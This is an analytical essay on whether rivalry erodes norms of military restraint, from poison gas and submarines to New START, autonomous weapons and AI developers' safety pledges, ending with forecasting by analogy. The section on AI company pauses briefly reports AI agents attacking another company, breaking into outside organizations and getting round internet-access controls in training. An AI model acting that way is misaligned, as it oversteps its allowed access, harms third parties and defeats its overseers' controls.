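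Better historical data could help researchers test whether technological rivalry leads to war. *Introducing the COW Arms Technology Data, 1816–2023* (2026) records when every state adopted each of 31 military technologies, from artillery to ballistic missiles. Earlier studies mostly measured military spending, which can miss a switch to a new kind of weapon. Researchers could use the new data to test whether states adopt a technology faster after seeing a rival adopt it, and whether war is more likely afterwards. The Global Military Spending Dataset, described in ICPSR's *New tool enables more robust research on world military spending*, combines older estimates that had gaps or used different currencies. Researchers could use it to check how many of the arms races identified in earlier studies depend on the choice of spending estimates.

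Cause and effect will be harder to separate. An ideal test would use arms races that began for reasons unrelated to hostility between the two countries. Arms races that follow a leader's death from natural causes might come close, since arms races are more likely under new leaders and hostility doesn't determine when such a death occurs. But a new leader may also be more willing to fight, which would affect the chance of war directly.

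There may never be enough cases to test whether arms races make war between nuclear powers more likely. To be reasonably sure of detecting a difference as large as the one between 26 and 8 percent, a researcher would need about 65 disputes that followed an arms race and 65 that did not, with enough wars among them to compare. Nuclear-armed states have fought each other directly only a few times, and never in an all-out war.

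## Whether rivalry destroys norms of restraint

Countries at war rarely use every weapon they have. In the Second World War, Britain and Germany bombed each other's cities for years but kept their poison gas in storage. Many people fear that renewed competition between great powers will end such restraint. The years from 1899 to 1945 provide the best test, because several great powers agreed on rules for new weapons and fought two world wars that gave them reasons to break those rules.

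### Violation, erosion and collapse

A norm has collapsed only when violations are open and common and violators no longer think they need an excuse, so researchers study violators' excuses as well as counting violations. Iraq used gas in its war with Iran in the 1980s, but Price and Tannenwald point out in *Norms and Deterrence* that its government did not admit doing so until the last year of the war. It then said that it supported the general ban and had acted to defend its territory. The attacks weakened the norm but did not destroy it, since even the main violator claimed to agree with it.

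*International Norm Disputes* (Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues, 2023) compares disputes over six norms, including the bans on torture and commercial whaling. It finds that a norm is likely to weaken when challengers reject its core claim, but usually stays strong when they dispute only how it applies, as long as the dispute does not become permanent. In the book's two historical cases, the slave trade and the licensing of private warships, the challengers' relative power also mattered. A norm is therefore in more danger when a great power rejects it than when a small state does.

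Another approach is to judge a rule's strength before anyone tests it. Legro (1997), in *Which norms matter?*, looked at how precise a rule was, how long it had lasted and how widely governments accepted it. *Theories of norm strength and erosion in international relations* notes that different measures have often led to competing conclusions. For example, when a country lawfully leaves a treaty, support for the rule falls without anyone violating it.

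Governments may also comply with a ban only because they don't want the weapon, so the most useful cases are those in which a government would have gained by breaking the rule.

### Poison gas

At a conference in The Hague in 1899, the European powers promised not to use shells that spread asphyxiating gas. No such weapon existed yet, and Price and Tannenwald report that delegates accepted the ban largely because they thought it unimportant. The ban applied only in wars between countries that had accepted it, and it lapsed if any other country joined the fighting.

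On 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres in Belgium opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas to the French lines. German officials could say that a cylinder was not a shell, but they also rejected the norm against gas itself, arguing that gas was no crueller than blowing men apart with artillery. Britain and France soon used gas too. By 1918 the norm had collapsed, and all the main armies were routinely firing gas shells. Gas killed about 90,000 people during the war.

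The norm against poison gas recovered within seven years of the First World War, partly by accident. After the war, chemical companies in Britain and the United States wanted tariffs, and the armies' gas departments wanted to avoid closure. Both exaggerated the danger of new gases, which frightened the public into supporting a ban. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a committee of experts unanimously advised treating gas like any other weapon and banning only its use against cities and other large groups of civilians. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a ban on all first use instead. The Washington agreement on gas never took effect, but diplomats used its wording for the Geneva Protocol of 1925.

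Many governments that accepted the new ban reserved the right to retaliate with gas, and the US Senate did not approve the protocol until 1974. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used gas in China. The Italians said that Ethiopia did not deserve to be ranked as a civilized nation. Price and Tannenwald argue from this that the norm protected industrial powers from one another but did not protect other peoples. Fear of retaliation also explains this pattern, because neither Ethiopia nor China could respond with much gas.

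The norm against gas warfare broke down in the First World War but largely held in the Second, even though the rivalry was at least as bitter. The European powers did not use gas on the battlefield in any sustained way during the Second World War, although Germany had about 12,000 tonnes of tabun, a nerve agent that the Allies knew almost nothing about.

### Submarines

Under the older rules of naval war, a warship had to stop a merchant ship, search it and get the crew to safety before sinking it. A submarine that surfaced to do this was easy to ram or shell, and it had no room for a captured crew. In February 1915, Germany declared the waters around Britain a war zone in which its submarines might sink ships without warning. In May one of them sank the British liner *Lusitania* and killed nearly 1,200 people, 128 of them American. Protests from Washington persuaded Germany to limit its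 attacks for much of the next two years. It dropped the limits in February 1917, and the United States entered the war in April.

In 1930 the great powers signed a treaty in London that applied the old requirements to submarines, and a protocol of 1936 made them permanent. Germany accepted the protocol that November. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, a German submarine sank the liner *Athenia* without warning, killing more than 100 people. The captain had exceeded his orders, and the German government denied responsibility. But the German navy lifted one restriction after another, and by August 1940 its submarines could sink almost any ship near Britain on sight. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

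In 1946 the Nuremberg tribunal found that Admiral Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines, had broken the 1936 protocol. It did not add to his sentence for this, partly because the British and American navies had also attacked ships without warning. The protocol was still law, but the Allies could not punish an enemy for breaking it without also condemning what their own navies had done.

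### The bombing of cities

Aerial bombing had the weakest rules. The Hague conference of 1899 banned dropping explosives from balloons for five years, and several powers refused to renew the ban in 1907. Lawyers drafted a code for air warfare in 1923, but no government ratified it.

When Germany invaded Poland on 1 September 1939, President Roosevelt asked the countries at war not to bomb civilians. Britain, France and Germany each agreed, provided that their enemies did the same. Germany bombed Warsaw heavily that month, but in western Europe both sides mostly held back until the following May. German aircraft destroyed the centre of Rotterdam on 14 May 1940, and British bombers attacked industrial targets in the Ruhr the next night. In late August, German crews bombed central London, probably because they had lost their way. Britain raided Berlin, and in September Germany began to bomb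 London night after night. By February 1942, British bombers were under orders to make the morale of German civilians their main target.

Mistakes could drive this escalation because no clear line separated a factory from the houses around it. Each side could also say, with some truth, that the other had escalated first.

The norm against bombing civilians later grew much stronger, especially in the United States. Most accounts attribute the air force's move towards precise weapons to moral pressure, but Goddard and Larkin think the causation ran the other way. If they are right, a norm may gain strength because a military has already decided that the more careful method suits it.

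### The naval limits of 1922 to 1936

At the Washington conference, Hughes also proposed that the American, British and Japanese navies scrap 66 large warships, some still under construction. The treaty of February 1922 capped total battleship tonnage in a ratio of 5 each for the United States and Britain, 3 for Japan, and 1.75 each for France and Italy. No battleship could displace more than 35,000 tons.

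The Washington treaty's battleship limits were comparatively easy to check because a battleship took years to build in a shipyard that foreigners could watch. Competition moved to cruisers, and the London treaty of 1930 limited those too. But many Japanese officers resented Japan's lower ratio. In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required, and the limits expired at the end of 1936. Less than a year later Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed.

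Japan's abandonment of the naval limits, while it was still at peace with the United States and Britain, is the period's clearest case of peacetime rivalry ending a restraint. The rules on gas, submarines and bombing broke down during wars. Rivalry had also led to the naval treaty, since all three governments wanted to avoid the cost of another naval race.

### Legro and military culture

The submarine rule failed within months of the start of the Second World War. It was precise and nearly every naval power had accepted it, so it should have lasted longer than other rules if strong rules produced restraint. In *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), the political scientist Jeffrey Legro explained British and German conduct by organizational culture, meaning a military's settled beliefs about how to win wars. These beliefs influence which weapons it buys, trains with and includes in its plans.

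| | The rule in 1939 | What the armed forces had prepared for | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships | Precise and widely accepted | German submarine crews trained to attack trade; the British navy relied on battleships | Germany soon dropped the limits; Britain moved more slowly |
| Poison gas | A clear ban, but many states reserved the right to retaliate | Neither army wanted to rely on gas | Both sides held back |
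| Bombing of cities | No treaty | Britain's air force planned to bomb the enemy's homeland; Germany's worked more closely with the army | Both sides escalated, and Britain made bombing central to its strategy |

The German army planned to win by moving fast, and gas would have slowed its own troops by contaminating the ground they had to cross. Between the wars, Britain's air force had defended its independence from the army and navy by arguing that bombers could win a war by themselves, so it had a strong reason to test that claim.

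Legro's explanation fits all three rows better than an explanation based on the strength of the rule. But the evidence comes mainly from two countries in one war, and a country's strategic position may have determined both its military culture and its conduct. Germany had a weak surface fleet and an enemy that depended on imported food, so it would probably have turned to submarines whatever its officers believed. Legro's argument is most useful as a warning to diplomats to look at what armed forces are training to do, because signing a treaty may not change that training.

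### Price and Tannenwald on taboos

Price, in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), and Tannenwald, in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), attribute more restraint to norms. They accept that armies were unprepared to use gas in the Second World War, but argue in a joint essay that this was because legal and moral opposition had stopped gas from becoming an ordinary weapon in the 1920s and 1930s. On this view, the military culture that Legro describes is partly a result of the norm.

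They also doubt that fear of retaliation was enough to prevent the use of gas. The United States did not use it against Japanese soldiers dug into caves and tunnels on Pacific islands, although it could have been very effective there and Japan had little ability to retaliate. Roosevelt had said publicly in 1943 that the United States would use gas only if its enemies did so first.

The taboo explains British decisions less well. In 1940, commanders planned to spray mustard gas on German troops if they landed on British beaches. In July 1944, Churchill asked his military chiefs to study a gas attack on Germany and dismissed moral objections. They advised against it because they thought gas would not win the war and Germany would retaliate. The norm may have kept gas out of ordinary planning, but Churchill, at least, was ready to abandon it in an emergency, and his chiefs' advice stopped him.

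Legro has more difficulty explaining restraint with nuclear weapons, because the American armed forces were fully prepared to use them. In the first decade after Hiroshima, the United States did not use them in Korea or in the crises over Berlin, Dien Bien Phu and the islands of Quemoy and Matsu near Taiwan, although the Soviet Union could do little to retaliate against American cities. Military culture mattered less because only the president could authorize a nuclear attack.

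The destruction in Japan did not by itself create the nuclear taboo. Price and Tannenwald point out that most Americans supported the bombing of Hiroshima, which followed months of firebombing, and that General Groves wanted to keep dropping atomic bombs as soon as they were ready. Objections grew later, once thermonuclear weapons had made the possible harm far larger. By 1953, Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, were complaining in private that a taboo limited what they could do. Their complaints are good evidence that the taboo existed, because they had no reason to invent a constraint they wanted to remove. The complaints do not show that the taboo decided any particular crisis, and Price and Tannenwald themselves list other reasons for restraint, including a shortage of bombs, doubts about their military value, the views of allies and luck.

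Public support for the nuclear taboo may be weaker than the record of non-use suggests. In a 2015 survey by the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, nearly 60 percent of American respondents approved of a nuclear strike that would kill two million Iranian civilians to save American soldiers in a hypothetical war. Answering a survey is much easier than ordering such a strike, but the result suggests that a president who broke the taboo might not face much opposition at home.

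### Morrow's data on the laws of war

James Morrow, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, studied compliance with the laws of war on a larger scale. According to a review by Chilton, his data cover all wars between states from 1899 to 1991. He divided each war into pairs of enemies and rated how well each side obeyed the laws on nine subjects, such as the treatment of prisoners and the protection of civilians.

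Morrow's main finding in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* is that reciprocity, in which each side treats the other as it has been treated, is stronger when both enemies have ratified the relevant treaty. A treaty defines what counts as a violation, so both sides know what will bring retaliation. Democracies are also more likely to obey a treaty they have ratified. For other governments, ratification by itself makes no difference, which is a reason to doubt that a Chinese or Russian signature would mean much without a way to respond to cheating.

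Ratification may not cause all of this good behaviour, because governments that already intend to follow a rule are more likely to ratify it. Morrow treats a democracy's ratification partly as a signal of that intention. The link with reciprocity is harder to explain this way, because reciprocity depends on what both enemies have done.

Compliance is worst where individual soldiers have the most scope to break the rules. Any soldier can kill a prisoner, but a gas attack usually needs stocks, equipment and orders from above. Reciprocity also works less well when the victim cannot tell whether an act was policy. The British government could not know in September 1939 that the captain who sank the *Athenia* had exceeded his orders.

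Morrow's book *Order within Anarchy* adds that violations occur early in wars. Simple bargaining would suggest the opposite. Suppose a violation brings a one-time gain of *G*, after which retaliation costs the violator *L* every month for the *M* months the war has left. Cheating pays if

*G* > *LM*

If breaking a rule gains a government 20 units once but loses it 2 units for each month the war continues, breaking it benefits the government only when the war has fewer than ten months left. The temptation should therefore grow as a war nears its end. The early violations may have occurred because governments often start wars expecting to win quickly, and so underestimate how long the war will last. They may also have occurred because governments that never intended to keep a rule have no reason to wait.

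Outsiders can also enforce a rule. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* argues that warring states are less likely to target civilians when they have good reason to expect other countries to coerce them if they do. Germany's decision to limit submarine attacks in 1915 and 1916 fits this argument, since it followed protests from the United States, which was strong enough to change the outcome of the war. Today few outsiders could put similar pressure on the United States or China.

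### Chemical weapons since 2013

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, went further than the Geneva Protocol by banning possession as well as use. By July 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stocks, including those of the United States and Russia.

Syria's government broke the ban on using chemical weapons during its civil war. An attack with the nerve agent sarin near Damascus in August 2013 killed hundreds of people, or more than 1,400 by the American count. The United States and Russia, though they backed opposite sides, agreed on a plan that removed about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. But Syrian forces kept some sarin and later used it, along with chlorine. Russia vetoed the renewal of an international investigation in 2017, and other members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. Rivalry weakened enforcement,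 but Syria's government always denied the attacks, and no other government openly copied them.

Ukraine is a more direct test because the accused is a great power. In May 2024 the US government said Russian forces were using tear gas and chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, to drive soldiers out of their trenches. The convention allows police to use tear gas but bans it as a method of warfare. International inspectors later found tear gas in samples from the Ukrainian front but did not say who had used it. Russia denies the charge, which suggests that the norm still has some influence. But frequent use could make irritants seem normal in war even while no one defends using nerve agents.

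### Withdrawals from the landmine treaty

The Ottawa treaty of 1997 bans mines that a person's weight can set off, because they keep killing civilians long after a war ends. More than 160 countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving, and Ukraine said it was suspending its membership. They argued that Russia's invasion of Ukraine, where Russian forces had laid mines on a huge scale, made the ban too dangerous to keep.

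The withdrawal of Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland from the Mine Ban Treaty is the strongest recent evidence that rivalry destroys norms. The five countries had agreed to give up anti-personnel mines even though Russia, their most likely enemy, kept them, and they changed their minds when an attack seemed more likely. However, they left by the treaty's own procedure, and most members stayed, including Norway, which also borders Russia. The withdrawals show that a ban is fragile when one side of a rivalry never accepted it, but not that rivals are unable to keep one.

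### The end of New START

New START was the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. According to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*, it allowed each country to deploy 1,550 warheads and 700 missiles and bombers, and provided for inspections. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, but the Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Садитесь, тройка!*, says the two countries were left with no limits, no unwritten understandings and no talks on new limits. Some Cold War agreements on avoiding accidental war remain in force.

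President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep the numerical limits for a time. The American government did not want to restrict itself while China's arsenal was growing, and it wants China in any new agreement. Russia wants talks to take account of British and French weapons, and France is expanding its arsenal and has stopped publishing its size. The case supports the claim that limits are harder to agree on among several powers than between two, because a ceiling that seems fair between two countries may leave one of them exposed to a third.

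Expiry does not mean that the norm against using nuclear weapons has weakened. *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026) reports that Trump, Xi and Putin reaffirmed at their November 2026 meeting in Shenzhen that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The article appeared in Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, and needs confirmation. Even if the report is correct, the statement is weak evidence of restraint, because five nuclear powers made the same declaration in January 2022, and the next month Russia invaded Ukraine and began hinting at nuclear use. Better evidence is that Russia has not used a nuclear weapon in more than four years of war.

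### Human control of nuclear launch

The United States, Britain and France said in 2022 that they would keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the United States and China recorded a similar understanding in 2024. The broader understanding that Bessent described in November 2026 remains unwritten. Russia has not made an equivalent commitment, and none of these statements provides for inspection.

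Cold War history suggests that rivals may refrain from fully automating nuclear retaliation out of self-interest. *The Dead Hand* (David Hoffman, 2009) describes how Soviet designers considered a system that would retaliate automatically if an attack killed the country's leaders. The government instead built Perimeter, which left the final decision to a few officers in a bunker. Soviet leaders had good reason to fear that a false alarm could launch their missiles. Their choice shows that a state can reject full automation without a treaty, but other nuclear powers might not do so under greater time pressure.

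### Autonomous weapons

Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it selects a target and attacks without anyone approving the strike (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). The laws of war apply to these weapons, but no treaty deals with them specifically. Governments have discussed such a treaty for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

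A review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Governments did not promise it would be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of experts will develop the text and recommend its legal form.

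Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reported that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Any of the convention's 128 members can block a decision. A month earlier, in a UN General Assembly committee where a majority is enough, 163 countries had backed a call for negotiations. According to the Ukrainian site LB.ua, Ukraine supported or would accept a protocol, even though its army relies heavily on drones. A country fighting for survival may therefore still want some limits, though Ukraine has not had to give anything up yet.

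Governments in these talks are still deciding whether to create a norm, so the talks cannot show that rivalry has destroyed one. They do show that leading military powers are reluctant to limit a weapon they expect to need. By contrast, delegates in 1899 agreed to ban gas shells when nobody had any and the ban seemed to matter little, and a 1995 protocol banned blinding lasers before armies depended on them. Human Rights Watch warns in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that autonomous weapons will become entrenched in military practice before a treaty exists. Legro's findings support that concern, since officers who have trained and planned with a weapon will be slower to give it up.

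Autonomous weapons could also weaken reciprocity. The International Committee of the Red Cross calls them unpredictable, and a victim may be unable to tell whether an attack on civilians was ordered or caused by a malfunction. Governments would face the problem of the *Athenia* more often, and an incident that nobody intended could set off retaliation.

### Pledges and pauses by AI developers

AI developers have also promised restraint and then had to decide whether to keep their word while competing. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of self-imposed safety rules, Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy so that it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). OpenAI had written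 in April 2025 that it might relax its own requirements if another developer released a dangerous system without comparable protection.

Anthropic's decision is good evidence that competition can weaken one company's promise, but not that a shared norm collapsed, because no rule ever required the whole industry to pause. The change resembles the reservations to the Geneva Protocol, which let governments use gas only after an enemy had broken the rule by using it first. Anthropic's new policy is more permissive, because it lets the company proceed when a rival is close behind, even if that rival is being just as careful.

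Pauses at two AI companies in the summer of 2026 suggest that rivalry does not always destroy restraint. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its newest models for release. It also kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had broken into outside organizations, stopped outside tests of their hacking skills and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

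In September OpenAI went further, saying it would pause all other training, testing and running of its most capable models with tools, such as internet access, after an agent in training got round controls on its internet access (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026).

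These decisions show that a leading company can stop valuable work in the middle of a race, contrary to the claim that competition makes any pause impossible. However, each company stopped after its own systems had caused trouble, when continuing could have led to more attacks, lawsuits or government action. The pauses in August were short and covered only part of the companies' work. These decisions are weak evidence that a company would stop because of a danger that had not yet appeared, or while a rival was about to overtake it.

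The pauses did not spread across the industry either. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, within days of OpenAI's second pause, although it restricted access at first. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. The companies came closest to reciprocity when Amodei promised on 12 September that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). A reciprocal pause would be stronger evidence of a norm, especially if a company stopped only because it could check that its rival had stopped too.

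The companies that paused compete mainly with one another and operate under the same government, so their behaviour is weak evidence of whether the United States and China could restrain each other. Biotechnology has had no comparable test, because scientists calling for moratoriums have asked laboratories to give up experiments, not a product on which a company's survival depended.

### When norms have survived rivalry

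Norms have lasted longest where they drew a simple line. Thomas Schelling, an economist and nuclear strategist, observed in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that "no gas" is easy to understand, whereas a rule that allows some gas leads to arguments about how much, where and by whom. The nuclear taboo is similarly simple because it covers small weapons as well as large ones, but bombing never had such a line. A rule that no machine may launch a nuclear weapon would be fairly clear, but a rule that humans must keep "meaningful control" over drones would leave each army to decide what counts as meaningful.

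Norms of restraint have also held better when armed forces did not depend on the weapon. In 1939 they depended on submarines but not on gas. The norm against using nuclear weapons is an exception, since armed forces planned to use them but political leaders kept the final decision. A norm against a dangerous use of AI would therefore have the best chance before armies or companies built their plans around that use. After that, it would need leaders willing to overrule them.

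For norms of restraint to hold between rivals, each side must be able to recognize a violation and respond to it. Britain and Germany each knew that the other could retaliate with gas if attacked with it, and foreign observers could watch battleships being built. The threat of retaliation is less useful when violations are secret, as the Soviet biological weapons programme showed. The same problem would arise if a company trained an AI model and used it only internally.

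The terms must also remain acceptable as power shifts. Japan abandoned the naval treaties because it would no longer accept lower limits than Britain and the United States, and American officials would not keep the New START limits while China was expanding its nuclear arsenal. Bans that apply equally to all countries avoid arguments over ratios, though they can also fail if an important rival stays out, as Russia did with landmines. A ban also requires the country with the most advanced technology to give up more, which is one reason the United States has resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons.

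## How well historical analogies predict

Comparing autonomous weapons with poison gas implies that a ban could hold even between bitter enemies, while comparing them with submarines implies that it would fail. Both comparisons can sound convincing before the outcome is known. Psychologists have studied how such analogies change people's advice, and a few researchers have tested whether they make forecasts more accurate.

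### How comparisons influence judgement

In *Seeing the past in the present*, Gilovich (1981) asked 42 political science students how the United States should respond to an invented crisis. All of them read about the same crisis, but he varied details that were irrelevant to the right response. In one version, refugees fled in boxcars and the briefing took place in Winston Churchill Hall, which recalled the Second World War. In another, refugees fled in small boats and the hall was named after Dean Rusk, the secretary of state during much of the Vietnam War. Students who read the first version favoured stronger intervention.

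People with relevant experience made the same kind of mistake. Gilovich asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate invented players, and they rated players higher when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional.

Gilovich's experiment used small groups, and participants faced no consequences for giving bad advice about an invented crisis. A blog post, *Moshik Temkin’s Assertions about the Limits of Analogical-Historical Reasoning* (2017), adds that he did not try to measure whether analogies lead to better decisions. But the name of a hall cannot improve anyone's advice, so the experiment is good evidence that people can adopt an analogy for bad reasons.

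After finding a past case, people have to decide who in the present corresponds to whom in the past. In *If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?*, Spellman and Holyoak (1992) asked 122 students in Los Angeles to suppose that Saddam Hussein was Hitler and to find matches for President Bush and four countries. They ran the study on 17 and 18 January 1991, just after the Gulf War began. A third of the students gave no match for Bush, the United States or both, although the comparison was common in the news.

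In Spellman and Holyoak's study, 34 of the 42 students who gave usable answers matched Bush and the United States with a leader and his own country, either Roosevelt and the wartime United States or Churchill and Britain. This choice also affected other matches. Half of the students who matched the United States with itself, and also found a match for Saudi Arabia, matched Saudi Arabia with Britain, but none of those who had matched the United States with Britain did.

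In a second experiment, 76 students first read one of four short histories of the Second World War, all accurate but stressing different people and countries. Among students whose answers were consistent, 11 of the 12 who had read about Roosevelt and American supplies matched Bush to Roosevelt, and 11 of the 13 who had read about Churchill and Britain matched him to Churchill. A speaker can therefore change an analogy just by choosing which true facts to mention. The roles matter because Britain went to war over Poland, while the United States stayed out for another two years until Japan attacked it.

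The students assigned roles coherently even though the experimenters had told them to take the main comparison for granted, so a coherent set of roles is weak evidence that an analogy is sound. Westad's comparison of China with imperial Germany produces a coherent set, but comparing China with the United States of 1900 would too, and that comparison implies a more peaceful future.

### Structured analogies

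Few studies have tested how accurately historical analogies predict. *Looking forward to the past* (Ghilani and colleagues, 2017) explains that research on these analogies is hard to combine because studies differ in their methods and definitions. The most direct test is in *Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007). Green and Armstrong wanted to keep people from ending their search at the first case that supported what they already thought.

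Officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery in Eastport, Maine, after deciding that the British port of Milford Haven was the best comparison, and they looked no further. Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe. In February 1996 the supertanker *Sea Empress* ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong's procedure has five steps:

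1. An administrator writes a short, accurate description of the situation, if possible with a list of outcomes.
2. The administrator recruits experts who are likely to know of similar situations, preferably at least five.
3. Each expert describes as many similar cases as possible, without yet considering how close they are.
4. The expert lists similarities and differences, scores each case from 0 to 10 for similarity, and picks the outcome on the list that best matches what happened in it.
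5. The administrator derives a forecast by a fixed rule, such as taking the outcome of the case with the highest score.

The third step should widen the search, and the fifth keeps experts from setting aside their own evidence at the end. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman saw how much difference a deliberate search can make when he was helping to design a school course in Israel. His team expected to finish its proposal in 18 to 30 months. He then asked a colleague who knew the field to recall similar projects. The colleague said that about 40 percent of such teams had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years. Kahneman's team ended up taking eight years to finish.

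Green and Armstrong tested the procedure on eight real conflicts, including a hostile takeover, a nurses' pay dispute and a sit-in by artists. Most of the conflicts were disguised, and experts chose from a list of three to six possible outcomes for each. The table shows the average across all eight.

| Method | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing at random | – | 28% |
| Experts using their own judgement | 106 | 32% |
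| Structured analogies | 97 | 46% |
| Structured analogies, from experts who thought of at least two cases and had direct experience of the closest | 23 | 60% |

Structured analogies did better in seven of the eight conflicts. An average gain this large would occur by chance alone about 4 percent of the time. But Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the methods at random, and people who could recall several cases from experience may simply have known more. The 60 percent figure also rests on only 23 forecasts.

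Only one of the conflicts was between countries. Two neighbours had moved troops to their border, and the downstream country was threatening to bomb the other's new dam. Structured analogies produced correct forecasts 92 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for unaided judgement. That is encouraging, but it is a single dispute over water. Excluding this dispute, the averages fall to 39 percent for structured analogies and 29 percent for unaided judgement.

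Other results in Green and Armstrong's 2004 working paper help explain the gain. In 22 cases, experts made a forecast that contradicted the analogies they had listed. These forecasts were right 25 percent of the time, while the fixed rule would have been right 45 percent. Discussing the problem with colleagues did not help, and experts with at least five years' experience in managing conflicts did slightly worse than the others.

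Forecasters' confidence did not indicate their accuracy either. In a companion study of unaided experts, summarized in INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, high-confidence forecasts were right 28 percent of the time and low-confidence forecasts 41 percent.

Green and Armstrong also tried using all 210 analogies instead of only each expert's closest. Accuracy fell to about 40 percent, so adding cases does not always improve a forecast. Some of the extra cases were presumably poor matches, and a researcher who enlarges a reference class risks the same problem.

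### Experts with one big idea

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 27,000 forecasts from 284 specialists in politics and economics, mostly in the 1980s and 1990s. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that the specialists as a group did little better than someone who gave every outcome the same chance. Simple statistical rules, such as assuming that a recent trend would continue, did better.

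Tetlock borrowed the labels "hedgehog" and "fox" from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs explain most events with one big idea, while foxes draw on many ideas and doubt themselves more readily. Foxes made more accurate forecasts. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range forecasts in their own field, where they knew enough to explain away awkward facts. When their forecasts failed, they were also more likely to claim that they had been nearly right or that the event would still happen.

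The fault in seeing every crisis as another 1914 or another Munich is relying on a single case, which is how a hedgehog reasons. An adviser who consults several conflicting precedents reasons more like a fox.

Tetlock later ran a forecasting project with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, as part of a tournament that an American intelligence research agency held from 2011 to 2015. They gave about an hour of training to some volunteers, chosen at random. The volunteers learned to start from a *base rate*, the share of similar past cases in which an event occurred, and then adjust for how the current case differed. The training improved accuracy by roughly 10 percent. Random selection makes this better evidence of cause and effect than the comparison of foxes and hedgehogs, although the training also covered other techniques.

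Most of the tournament's questions had answers within a year. In Tetlock's earlier research, accuracy fell towards chance at about five years. People who warn of great-power war often look further ahead than that, so even good forecasting habits may help them only a little.

### The record of the 1914 analogy

Fred Lawson, a political scientist who reviewed Westad's book, credits the phrase "the 1914 analogy" to Miles Kahler. Kahler examined the comparison in Foreign Affairs at the end of 1979, when the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States in nuclear weapons and seemed the obvious counterpart to imperial Germany. In the spring of 1980, after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, West German chancellor Helmut Schmidt also compared the situation with July 1914. The Cold War ended about ten years later without a war between the superpowers.

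The comparison with 1914 returned as the centenary of the First World War approached. In January 2014 the Japanese prime minister, Shinzo Abe, told journalists in Davos that Japan and China were in a similar position to Britain and Germany, which had gone to war despite trading heavily with each other. The historian Margaret MacMillan had published a long essay on the parallels a few weeks earlier. Japan and China have not gone to war since.

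The great crisis of 2014 was Russia's seizure of Crimea, which led to the full invasion of Ukraine in 2022. People who had warned in general terms that the world was becoming more dangerous could fairly claim to have been right. But Abe had named different countries, and the war has not become one between great powers.

Writers once compared the Soviet Union to Germany, and now they compare China to it. Lawson notes that Westad moves the main danger from Europe to East Asia. Changing the roles can be reasonable when power has shifted, but it also means that a failed warning never has to count against the next one, because each is about a different pair of countries.

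A better test is whether the steps that led to war in 1914 are happening again. Germany backed Austria-Hungary that July partly because it feared losing its one dependable ally. If Russia is the new Austria-Hungary, as Westad suggests, China should feel similar pressure. So far the analogy has been wrong on this point. Lawson thinks Russia's armed forces are strong enough that China feels no need to rescue it, which he says is why the war in Ukraine has not drawn in others.

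### What an unfulfilled warning shows

A peaceful decade counts heavily against someone who was sure of war but hardly at all against someone who thought it unlikely but possible. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of a great-power war in the next ten years at 5 percent and an analyst puts it at *p*. If no war comes, the evidence favours the sceptic by

0.95/(1 − *p*)

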